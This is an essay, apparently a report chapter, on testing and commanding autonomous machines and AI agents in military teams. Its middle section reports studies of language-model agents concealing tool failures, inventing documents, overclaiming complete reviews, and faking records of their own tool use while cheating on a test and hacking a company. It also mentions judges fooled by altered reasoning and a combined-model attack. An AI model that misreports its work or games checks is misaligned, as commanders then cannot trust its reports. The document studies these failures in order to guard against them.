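*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on planning. Participants gave orders to several uncrewed vehicles, and an agent recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Every participant did eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first plan was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent, so a participant who always accepted the first plan would have been right 62.5% of the time.

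Performance and trust both rose as the display explained more. Barnes and colleagues report that misuse and disuse both fell with the two fuller displays, which is stronger evidence than the gains in performance and trust. Participants did not take longer to respond or have a greater workload.

Kimberly Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment but separated uncertainty from the rest of level 3. The first display gave levels 1 and 2, the second added predictions, and the third added uncertainty. People again did best with the fullest display, and Barnes and colleagues note that the improvement was clearest when the right answer was to reject the agent's first choice. This time, though, people took significantly longer to respond as the displays added information. This may be partly because the new layout moved the explanations from the map to a separate area below it. A few more seconds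 are worth it for an officer choosing a route if they help catch a bad plan, but a mortar crew under fire may not have that time.

Showing uncertainty was less useful in the Autonomous Squad Member studies, which simulated a small robot carrying supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while monitoring the robot through a panel of icons. In the main experiment, each person used four displays: level 1, levels 1 and 2, all three levels without uncertainty, and all three with it. Adding predictions helped people understand the robot's reasons and foresee its actions, and it also raised their trust. These effects were modest, with the display accounting for roughly 6% of the variation in understanding and 10% of the variation in trust. Showing uncertainty brought no further benefit, and Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency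 On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, likewise found that it did not increase trust. None of the displays increased participants' workload.

The difference probably comes from the task. People choosing between two plans could use the uncertainty information to change their decision, but people watching a robot walk to its rally point had little to decide. Users may also dislike information that helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency (2016)* evaluated a similar planning interface and found that performance rose when the display showed uncertainty, although usability appeared to drop.

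Extra detail in a report can lead to worse decisions. Julia Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy with the help of an agent called RoboLeader, which sometimes recommended a change of route. One version gave only the recommendation. The second added a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead". The third also gave the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". When participants knew little about the alternative route, the reason made them less complacent and improved their choices, but adding the hour returned performance to about the level seen with no reason. People also reported more trust in the agent when it gave no reason or included the hour than when it gave the reason alone, which is a good reason not to judge a report by how much its readers trust it.

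Soldiers can hardly leave the time out of a report, since acting on old information can get them killed. But "1 hour" could mean that the fog is an hour old, an hour away or due to last an hour. "Fog seen at 05:10" would be clearer, although the experiment did not test that wording.

In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons helped less. People who rated themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others when the agent gave them its reasons. A unit that wants one standard display should therefore test it on its own soldiers, including those who tend to accept any recommendation.

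### A software pilot in a drone crew

A machine whose display explains its actions well may still fail to report information at the right moment. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the best-known test of this, in which a software pilot joined a human navigator and a human photographer in a drone crew. All three communicated by text chat. The Air Force Research Laboratory built the pilot on ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human thinking, and gave it a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

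Each crew had to photograph 11 or 12 targets in a mission of up to 40 minutes. For each target, the navigator sent the pilot the details, the pilot agreed on a height and speed with the photographer, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. Thirty crews flew five missions each. Ten had the software pilot, ten had a novice human pilot, and ten had an experimenter who played an expert pilot and followed a script for requesting and sharing information.

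| Average | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score, starting from 1,000 | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score, starting from 1,000 | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates within the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |

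The 44-point difference in team score between the software pilot's crews and the novices could easily be chance. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) reports the same result and adds that the software pilot's crews processed their targets less efficiently. The software had scored 889 in 120 trial runs with simple software partners, so it could fly well enough, but with people it averaged 608.

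The crews with a software pilot exchanged the fewest status updates, about a quarter fewer than the novice crews and two-fifths fewer than the expert's crews. Cooke and colleagues conclude that these crews relied more on asking for information than on volunteering it. I doubt that they relied on asking, because they also asked the fewest questions. The counts also cover the whole crew, so they don't isolate the pilot. Still, information moved less in both directions in these crews, and the crews didn't learn. Novice crews halved their questions over the five missions, presumably because they came to know what their teammates would tell them and when, whereas the software pilot's crews asked as many questions at the end as at the start.

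The expert's crews scored 60% more than the novices' crews, though both had the same kind of students in the other two seats. Better flying explains some of the difference, but Cooke and colleagues credit passing and requesting information at the right time. Only the expert's crews improved over the missions. Good reporting seems to help a lot even in a crew of three.

The software pilot also stopped interacting in four of its fifty missions, even though its teammates were sending well-formed messages on time. The researchers treated this as a technical fault and filled in the missing scores with statistical estimates. That is reasonable in a study of coordination, but it makes the software pilot look better than it was, because a crew in the field would have had to fly those missions too.

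This pilot's teammates had to follow a template when phrasing messages. A language model could handle far more phrasings, but it might not volunteer the right facts. A tester can check this by counting the updates it gives unprompted.

### How many reports one person can read

If more updates help a crew of three, a commander with twenty machines might want to hear from them all constantly. Suppose each one reports every five minutes and each report takes ten seconds to read:

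20 machines × 12 reports × 10 s = 2,400 s = 40 minutes in every hour

Almost all of these 240 messages would confirm that nothing has changed. Under reporting by exception, a machine reports only when it crosses a threshold or when an expected event fails to happen. Suppose each machine has two exceptions an hour, and each takes 20 seconds because there is something to think about:

20 machines × 2 reports × 20 s = 800 s = about 13 minutes in every hour

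If a reason and a forecast add ten seconds to each exception report, the total rises to 20 minutes, still half the time routine reports take. Brevity also matters because, as Barnes and colleagues mention, military units need to keep their communications to a minimum. Every transmission can help an enemy find the sender.

As with fan-out, the average understates the load at the busiest moments. If an attack makes all twenty machines report at once, the commander needs 400 seconds (nearly seven minutes) to read everything. By the time she finishes, a truck moving at 30 km/h will have travelled more than three kilometres. Software should therefore sort the queue by her critical information requirements and merge duplicates, so that three drones watching the same truck produce one report with three sources.

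The larger weakness of reporting by exception is that the lieutenant cannot tell why the drone is silent. The road may be empty, or the drone may have crashed, lost its link or frozen like the software pilot. Its camera may be fogged, or it may have detected the trucks but labelled them as sheds.

A machine can show that it is still in contact by sending a heartbeat, a tiny automatic message at fixed intervals. Software at the other end alerts a person only when several messages in a row are missing. If a drone sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and the alarm sounds after three misses, the lieutenant in command learns within about half a minute that the drone has gone quiet. Normally, she doesn't have to monitor the signal.

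The number of misses matters. Suppose the radio loses one heartbeat in ten at random. Each machine sends 360 an hour, and a run of at least three losses starts when three in a row go missing after one that arrived:

three misses: 20 × 360 × 0.9 × 0.1³ = about 6.5 false alarms an hour

five misses: 20 × 360 × 0.9 × 0.1⁵ = about one every 15 hours

Waiting for five misses takes another 20 seconds but removes nearly all the false alarms. In practice, losses come in clusters, for instance when a vehicle drives behind a hill, so a unit should measure losses on its own radios before choosing how many misses to wait for.

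An ordinary heartbeat shows only that a transmitter and some software are running. A better one comes from the program that does the task and includes evidence of recent work, such as the time of the last camera image it analysed. Each heartbeat should also have a number and a signature, or an enemy could record a few and replay them after shooting the drone down. When radio silence rules out heartbeats, the commander can instead agree on set times for the drone to report and, for example, send a scout if it has not reported by 06:20.

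Heartbeat signals don't reveal that a drone is mistaking trucks for sheds, because its software detects no fault. A short routine summary gives a person a chance to notice the mistake. If each machine sends one every half hour and each takes five seconds to read, twenty machines add a little over three minutes of reading an hour.

### Reports that are wrong

The most common fault in a machine's reports is probably unintentionally presenting an inference as an observation. For example, a drone in fog may be able to see only 60% of a road. If it reports "no vehicles on the road", it has guessed about the other 40%, and the lieutenant who receives the report can't tell. A longer report, such as "no vehicles on the 60% of the road I can see", is much safer.

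Qualifiers also get lost as reports move up the hierarchy. Richard and colleagues point out that in a chain of agent steps, each output becomes the next input. Suppose a drone reports "probably trucks" and three agents summarise the message in turn. If each agent keeps the word "probably" 90% of the time, it reaches the commander about 73% of the time (0.9³), and in the other 27% of cases the commander reads only "trucks".

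Language-model agents also often misstate what they themselves have done, which is a more troubling kind of error. *MCAIR (2026)* counts a final report as unfaithful when the agent reports completing a task but the record of its actions shows that it did not. This test does not require judging whether the agent meant to deceive.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) takes its title from research on people who hide bad news from their superiors. It tested 11 models on 200 tasks in which something was broken or missing. When the file-reading tool was broken, the models on average answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of cases. When the right file was unreadable and a similar one was stored alongside it, they used the wrong file without saying so 54% of the time. In a headquarters, this could lead staff to plan an attack using the previous day's enemy positions.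 When asked to download a document that didn't exist and then work from it, the models invented the document in 45% of cases. GPT-5 never invented a document without saying that it was synthetic, but it failed to mention the broken tool about as often as the average model.

Those tasks were impossible, which is unusual, but Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used tasks the agents could have finished. They asked 12 newer models to review collections of files, such as a software repository before release, and to explain how they had scoped the review. They then checked the record to see which files each agent had opened. A single distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened.

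In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file untouched. Its report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs. In about half of the incomplete runs, the model explicitly claimed a full review, and in another quarter it did not mention the untouched files. The rate of misleading reports among incomplete runs ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and was no lower for more capable models.

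These reports hid how much the agents had missed. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete missed 77%, but their readers knew there was more to check.

A force should not apply the 55% figure to its own agents. Smyth and colleagues covered only five scenarios, and they made the tasks long and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The finding is also much more relevant to staff agents than to vehicles. An instrument can report a drone's battery level directly, without a language model writing a sentence about it, but a headquarters would want an agent specifically to read large numbers of documents and report what matters. A commander who reads "all intelligence reports reviewed,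 no threat to the ford" should ask for the list of reports reviewed.

Orchestrators don't solve the problem. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents, more files were read, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. They also quote documentation in which Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims "without verifying them".

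### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to make failures explicit. *Fabrication After Tool Failure (2026)* found that when a tool fails, agents assert a value they don't have, or invent a reason for withholding it, in 10 to 25% of cases. The rate depends almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicates the failure. An agent that learns its tool has failed reports the failure honestly. A sensor should therefore return "failed" in a fixed field and never an empty result, which an agent may interpret as an empty road.

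This can't be the whole answer, because the broken tools in the experiments by Guo and colleagues returned error messages, and the agents hid the failures anyway. Those experiments used older models, and many of the tasks required an answer in a strict format. A sensor with mud on its lens also returns no error message, because it doesn't detect that it has failed.

Armies should be particularly careful with strict report formats. When Guo and colleagues dropped the format requirement, the share of hidden failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model, from 95% to 72.5% for another and from 87.5% to 52.5% for a third. A SALUTE report has six compulsory fields, so an agent that has observed only four of them is under much the same pressure to fill in the other two. Armies have good reasons to keep the format, so the sensible change is to accept "not observed" as a valid entry in every field,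 though nobody seems to have measured how much this helps.

Telling the agent to be honest partly works. When Guo and colleagues added instructions not to guess and to report anything abnormal, the rate of hidden failures across the three models fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. This is a large improvement for a few sentences of text, but the remaining rate is still far too high for a commander to ignore.

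Better training may help more. Smyth and colleagues suspect that developers reward agents for appearing to finish their work, since a grader who sees only a confident summary can't tell whether the work was done. OpenAI has trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the reviews they didn't complete.

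The most dependable remedy is to have ordinary software write part of the report from the record of the agent's actions, with lines such as "opened 31 of 40 reports" or "camera covered 60% of the road". Each claim can be labelled "observed", "inferred" or "passed on" and linked to the picture or document behind it, so that the lieutenant can check a sighting with one tap.

A coverage figure can overstate how much an agent has read, because an agent can open a document without reading all of it. Among the runs that touched every file, 18% had read less than half of the lines. The agent also must not be able to alter the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by Model Evaluation and Threat Research of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs that the agents had faked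 records of their own tool use.

Before ordering a fire mission or any other irreversible action, the commander should get a second source that doesn't depend on the first, such as a sentry who can see the target or another drone's camera. Two agents that run the same model and read the same file count as one source, even when their reports match.

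## Testing the team before and after it is fielded

A commander can make good use of a machine's reports only if she knows how often it fails and how quickly her people notice. Testers therefore have to examine the machine alone, the machine with its operator, and the whole unit. A drone may recognise vehicles well on a test range while its operator ignores it, and a drone and operator that work well together may still slow down the platoon.

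| Subject of the test | Measures | A possible result for the lieutenant's drone |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Tasks completed, breaches of limits, differences between identical runs | It finds 18 of 20 vehicles and never crosses the river |
| The pair | Correct decisions, reliance when the machine is right and when it is wrong, time to notice a fault | The operator notices a frozen camera picture after 40 seconds |
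| The unit | Success of the operation, people tied up, effect of losing the machine | The platoon secures the ford on time, with one rifleman fewer |

A short run of clean trials proves little about breaches of limits. If a drone crosses the river on a fraction p of its flights, the chance of seeing no crossing in n independent flights is (1 − p)^n. After 30 clean flights, the true rate could still be almost one in ten, since

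(1 − 0.095)^30 = 0.05

so a drone that bad would pass the test one time in twenty. The tester needs about 300 clean flights to rule out a rate of one in a hundred with the same confidence.

The tester plants a fault, such as a frozen camera picture, and times how long each operator takes to notice it. The slowest times matter more than the average, and the tester should also count the operators who never notice.

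Researchers have neglected some of these measures. The psychologist Thomas O'Neill and his colleagues reviewed 76 studies of people working in teams with autonomous agents. O'Neill reports in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* that 70 of the studies measured performance, but only 15 measured coordination and six measured whether members had a shared picture of the work.

### Calibrated trust

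An operator's trust in a machine is calibrated when the operator relies on it as much as its performance in the situation at hand warrants. A tester who measures only how often the operator accepts the machine's advice can badly misjudge calibration. Suppose a drone labels 100 vehicles as military or civilian, 80 of them correctly, and three operators each check every label.

| Operator | Correct labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
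|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Accepts four labels in five at random | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Looks hard at labels from blurred pictures | 72 | 4 | 88 |

The operator who accepts at random does worst, even though the 80% acceptance rate matches the drone's accuracy. The careful operator rejects eight correct labels but catches sixteen errors, which gives her 72 + 16 = 88 correct decisions. Her trust is the best calibrated because it varies with the quality of the picture. A tester should still report the two kinds of mistake separately, because accepting a wrong "military" label could get a farmer killed.

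Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit. They want armies to record rejections and the reasons for them. Planting a few known errors would also help distinguish the two causes, because an operator who approves out of habit will approve the errors.

People often fail to catch an AI's errors. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) examined two tasks that involved judging the sentiment of a text and one that used questions from a law school admission test. When the AI was right, people working with it scored 6.3, 11.3 and 24.7 percentage points higher than people working alone. On all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, they scored lower than people working alone. The teams achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have made by taking the AI's answer whenever it was right and otherwise answering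 as an unaided person would.

### Whether the team beats its members

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). But they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

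Teams did better than either member alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine.

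The pattern is the same with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Across 1,955 results, people with AI beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the analysis cannot show that dividing the work was the cause. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

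These averages conceal large differences between tasks. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested a team in which a conventional optimisation program recommended how much stock to order, a language model revised the recommendation, and a person made the decision. It reports that this team scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, in which only the person or only the language model worked from the program's recommendation.

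An army that must keep a person in a decision for legal or ethical reasons can justify adding the machine by showing that the team performs better than the person alone. It should still test the machine alone, to learn how much performance the team loses through a poor interface. Even an operator who lowers average accuracy from 73% to 69% may be worth having if she prevents errors that would kill civilians.

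Most of these experiments involved a person taking advice. The studies in O'Neill's review are closer to military teams, because each machine had its own role and worked with others towards a common goal. Those teams tended to perform worse than all-human teams, and the machines were no more useful when the task was difficult. Greater machine autonomy tended to help, although a more recent review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, concludes that its effects vary. O'Neill cautions that the research took place in laboratories, with students who had little at stake. The research also predates current language models, so its findings about machine teammates may be out of date.

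### Military trials in 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force has come closest to a controlled comparison, in a series of experiments called DASH. In the first, in April 2025, battle managers worked through a simulated combat scenario with their usual tools, then similar ones with prototype software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that decisions took about a seventh of the time with the software, which also produced three times as many valid solutions with about the same error rate as the humans.

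The crews always used the software second, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. A fairer trial would have half the crews use it first. In the second experiment, according to Henley (2025), machines took less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human teams, though a commander still has to read the options.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third experiment, held in September 2025, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of theirs met that standard.

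There are good reasons to discount the gap. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that the developers of the best tool had carefully reformatted the briefing data for it. The task was one of 13 planning steps, and none of the tools was ready for operational use. Comparing the best of several tools with typical human performance also favours the machines.

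Even taken at face value, the figures of 97% and 48% only compare machines with people. They don't show whether officers choosing among the machine's plans would do better or worse than the machine alone, and the results of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest they could do worse. The next trial should test people alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same problems.

Ukraine has far more experience in real combat, but its field records have no comparison group. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 19 in 20 robot tasks were supply or evacuation. The amount the brigade's robots delivered each month rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later.

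The mission count is strong evidence that the robots are useful for carrying things under fire, but weaker evidence about machines as subordinates, because it doesn't separate robots that people steered from robots that chose their own actions. The success rate also depends on what is counted. In one rescue, the Russians destroyed six robots before a seventh brought back a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days, and no rescuers died. That is one success in seven if we count robots, or one in one if we count rescues.

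Most reports of greater autonomy describe demonstrations, which show that something can work at least once. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reports that a ground robot covered almost 20 kilometres in November 2026 with nobody steering. The crew had scanned the route beforehand and were free to watch for mines and drones during the drive. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reports a longer operation that the manufacturer calls a world first.

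Failures are just as informative. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Ukraine attacked Russian positions with 28 armed ground robots and no soldiers, and that Russian drones defeated the robots.

Uncrewed wingmen are at the demonstration stage too. In December 2025, an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, shot down a target drone with a missile while working with a crewed fighter and a radar plane. The test showed that the aircraft could share a target and hit it. An air force would have to fly a crewed fighter with an uncrewed wingman and a pair of crewed fighters against the same opponents many times to find out whether the mixed pair does better.

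Ground units could run a randomized comparison of soldiers and software with fairly few extra resources. For supply runs where either would be acceptable at the wheel, a brigade could toss a coin before each run to choose between them, then record arrivals, losses and the soldiers' time. After a few hundred runs, it would know more about how the two compare than it could learn from any demonstration.

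### What a test result takes for granted

Even a well-designed trial supports a decision to field a machine only when combined with an argument that the trial resembles the conditions the machine will meet. Richard and colleagues describe the case for fielding as a claim (the agent keeps to its limits), evidence (it kept to them in 300 trials), and this argument, which they think is the weak part for software agents.

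To find out why, they collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and worked out which assumptions about the system under test each practice depends on. They identified eight, all of which hold less well for agents.

| Assumption | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | It combines actions in ways nobody listed |
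| Testers know what inputs it will receive | It chooses its own sources |
| Its connections to other systems are fixed | Tools and subagents can join later |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | A small early difference changes the later steps |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| Its objective is fixed | It reorders its goals as the situation changes |
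| Parts behave the same once combined | One agent's output is another's input |
| A person can supervise it | It can be too opaque, fast or changeable to follow |

Suppose an agent proposes two moves. The first would shift a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The second would shift the unit screening the main attack, leaving the attack without a screen an hour before it starts. A tester who classifies both as "move a unit" and samples only one may never see the dangerous proposal.

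Agents can also be less safe together than separately. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, but less than 3% of the time by attacking either model alone. These were not military systems, but the result is a good reason to test the whole team together.

Richard and colleagues inferred most of the weaknesses from how agents work and from descriptions of test methods. They ran no tests, and most of the relevant literature was written before such agents were in use. Classified programmes may also have solutions that aren't public. So an army should check the eight assumptions on each particular agent, as some may hold well enough.

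Human officers would also violate many of these assumptions, because they choose their sources, remember things and change their priorities. Armies cope by watching an officer for years and gradually widening her responsibilities. A similar approach would suit agents, though it would work less well for an agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months.

### Initiative or insubordination

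The assumption of a fixed objective suits a machine subordinate especially poorly, because commanders want subordinates to change their priorities when the situation changes. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with a case they call "initiative or insubordination".

Richard and colleagues describe an agent that adjusts lower headquarters' priorities during a campaign. When it changes a priority, it may be responding properly to new intelligence, or it may have misread the commander's intent and be pursuing the wrong objective. The two look the same from outside. Each lower headquarters then reassigns its units to match, so the uncertainty spreads down the hierarchy, and the commander cannot tell which assumptions lie behind the current priorities. Richard and colleagues regard telling the two causes apart as an open problem.

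Suppose an agent divides fuel between the company crossing at the ford and another company guarding the east road. At nine o'clock, just after a report of enemy armour on the road, it switches the fuel to the company there. This makes sense if the colonel wants to keep the ford open for supply convoys until the next night, but it is a mistake if he only needs the ford to get the battalion across by noon. The agent would give the same order whether it had correctly understood the first intent or mistaken the second for the first.

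A tester could separate the two causes by varying the intent and the intelligence independently in a simulation. Each cell of the table shows which company should have priority for fuel.

| The colonel's intent | No new report | Enemy armour on the east road |
|---|---|---|
| Get the battalion across by noon | Crossing company | Crossing company |
| Keep the ford open until tomorrow night | Crossing company | Guards on the east road |

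In the right-hand column, only the intent varies, so an agent that switches the fuel in both cells is reacting to the armour and ignoring the intent. In the bottom row, only the intelligence varies, and an agent that switches the fuel in both cells has changed its priorities without new information.

Because an agent's behaviour varies between runs, the tester should repeat each cell, say 50 times. Suppose the agent switches the fuel in 45 of the 50 runs where it should, and in 20 of the 50 where it shouldn't because the colonel wants speed, even though armour appears. If the two situations are equally common, 20 out of 65 switches, or 31%, are failures to follow the colonel's intent.

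Several experienced officers should agree on the correct priorities before they see the agent's answers, and the tester should drop any case they dispute. The agent should start every run with the same memory. The tester should also reword each intent, in case the agent is responding to particular words, and try an irrelevant report of similar length, in case it is responding to the arrival of any message.

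Holding the intelligence fixed is hard when the agent chooses its own sources. Richard and colleagues describe tools that record every outside response and replay it later, but an agent given a different intent may ask a question that has no recorded response. The tester could instead build a simulated world with fixed facts and log what the agent reads, then repeat the runs, handing it the same documents directly. If the errors disappear, the agent was searching badly, not misreading the intent.

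Staff could use a similar method after a puzzling switch in the field. They would copy the agent's state from just before the switch, remove the armour report and run the copy several times. If the copy still moves the fuel, the report probably wasn't the cause. They would then restore the report and state the intent more plainly. If the copy no longer makes the switch, the agent had probably misread the original wording. This method needs complete records and takes time, but it is a better guide to the cause than the agent's own explanation, because agents often misreport their work.

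### Claims that testing can support

Richard and colleagues think that testing cannot currently support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command and control". They propose ten narrower claims, which testers could support once the methods mature. The main ones are that:

- the agent is fit for a stated role in stated conditions
- evaluators can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even when the final answer looks acceptable
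- software checks the most consequential actions against rules before they take effect
- differences between identical runs stay within a stated range

Stated operating conditions and step-by-step checks of plans both have limits. The idea of stated conditions comes partly from self-driving cars, whose developers can specify the roads, weather and speeds, but an enemy will try to push a military agent outside its conditions. To check plans step by step, testers may use another language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judge's false positives by up to 90%. They therefore consider such judges better for sorting cases than for certifying a system.

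A usable claim about the fuel agent might be that it advises one battalion using data from five named databases, cannot issue transfers, and matched the officers' priorities in 95% of 200 simulated runs. Testers can establish that rate, but whoever approves the agent for use has to decide whether it is good enough.

Richard and colleagues leave out the claim that a person can supervise the agent, because testing it requires experiments on people as well as a stable measure of the agent's performance. This is a serious gap, since governments routinely promise human oversight. A practical place to start is to plant errors in the agent's work and measure how often the supervisor catches them.

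### Training commanders and machines together

O'Neill reports that training people and machines to work as a team produced consistently positive results, although the evidence again comes from students in laboratories.

Practice also changes trust. In the third DASH experiment, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical at first but came to see the AI as a helpful starting point, describing some of its outputs as "about 80% solutions". Overall trust rose during the experiment. The organisers should also have wanted trust in the weaker tools to fall, and an average across all the tools wouldn't show whether it did.

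Good joint training would let the commander see the machine fail. Early exercises could contain many planted errors, each explained afterwards, so that she learns what kinds of mistake it makes. In later exercises, errors should be about as frequent as in real operations, or she may learn to distrust the machine too much. She should also practise writing orders, correcting backbriefs and carrying on when the link to the machine is lost, and her unit should sometimes lose the machine halfway through an exercise.

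The machine may change during training as well. Developers can use the exercises to correct its misunderstandings of particular phrases, and some agents will remember a commander's preferences. An agent that closely fits one lieutenant may confuse the sergeant who takes over from her, so he should train with it too. The developers should freeze the machine before the final test. To learn whether the joint training helped, a unit could compare its teams with others whose people and machines practised separately for the same number of hours.

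### Retesting after updates and accumulated memory

An update that makes a machine more accurate can still make its team perform worse. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed this in 2019 with AI systems whose updates introduced new errors in cases where people had learned to trust them. After an update, testers should therefore retest the machine both alone and with its operators, and tell the operators which kinds of error are new.

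Changes in memory are harder to manage because nobody announces them. In Richard and colleagues' warship scenario, the agent passes observations and its own inferences to the next watch without marking which is which. Its behaviour drifts as these accumulate, but the software version stays the same, so the usual rules don't require a retest. Wiping the memory would restore the agent to its tested state, but would also remove much of what makes it useful.

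One way to check whether an agent has changed since it passed its tests is to keep a frozen copy from that time. At intervals, testers give the frozen copy and the agent in service the same sample of real inputs. Some disagreement is normal, since even the frozen copy can respond differently to the same input. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 12 of 200 inputs, while the agent in service disagrees with the frozen copy on 28. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the agent has probably changed.

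The change may be an improvement, since the agent may have learned something true about the enemy. Testers can look for the cause by varying the agent's memory while keeping everything else the same. If removing one stored item restores the old behaviour, an officer can check whether that item is correct and delete it if it isn't.

Borrowing from aviation and nuclear power, Richard and colleagues also suggest reopening the approval when the agent's measured behaviour changes, even if nobody has changed the software. How large the change must be is still an open question. If the threshold is too low, the agent will be retested too often and operators will start to ignore the alarms. If the baseline keeps adapting to recent behaviour, a slow decline may never set off the alarm, which is a good reason to keep the frozen copy. Adding a subagent should also reopen the approval, because testing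 the new subagent alone doesn't show how the group will behave. Until the retest is finished, the commander can restrict the agent to giving advice.

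## Keeping a human commander answerable

Even a machine that has passed every test will sometimes do harm, and somebody then has to answer for it. Militaries already hold commanders accountable without proving a crime. A ship's captain can lose his command because the ship ran aground while he slept, even though he wouldn't go to prison for it. Commanders can be accountable for machines in much the same way, since a lieutenant can answer to her superior for a drone much as she does for her mortars. It is much harder to hold a commander criminally liable for what a machine does.

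### Command responsibility

In the law of war, command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for crimes that subordinates commit, even if he never ordered them. A court has to find four things:

1. The accused was the superior of the people who committed the crime.
2. He had effective control over them, meaning the practical ability to prevent the crime or punish it.
3. He knew about the crime or had reason to know. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether he had information that put him on notice. The statute of the International Criminal Court asks whether he "should have known".
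4. He failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent the crime or punish those who committed it.

If a lieutenant hears that her soldiers have shot prisoners and does nothing, she can be guilty even though she didn't shoot anyone. Each element of this liability is hard to apply when a drone does the killing.

A war crime normally requires a guilty state of mind, which the law doesn't recognise in a machine. A drone that kills civilians therefore hasn't committed a crime for which its superior could be liable. Government experts negotiating at the UN on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) have provisionally accepted in their draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that the law of war places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

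The lieutenant also has weaker effective control over a drone than over soldiers. When soldiers are out of radio contact, she still has some control over them because they know she can punish them afterwards. Once jamming cuts off a drone, her only control is the limits she set before launch. She may know that its software sometimes mistakes farm trucks for army trucks, but that is different from knowing that a subordinate is about to commit a crime. Afterwards, she can ground the drone or have its software corrected, which may prevent another mistake but punishes nobody.

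A legislature could fill part of this gap by making it an offence to keep using a weapon after learning that it strikes civilians unlawfully. Judges should not create such an offence by stretching the existing doctrine, because people must be able to know in advance what the criminal law forbids.

The doctrine still applies to the people around the machine. If a corporal deliberately sends a drone to kill civilians, he has committed a crime, and his superior is liable if she had reason to know and did nothing.

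### A strike on the wrong truck

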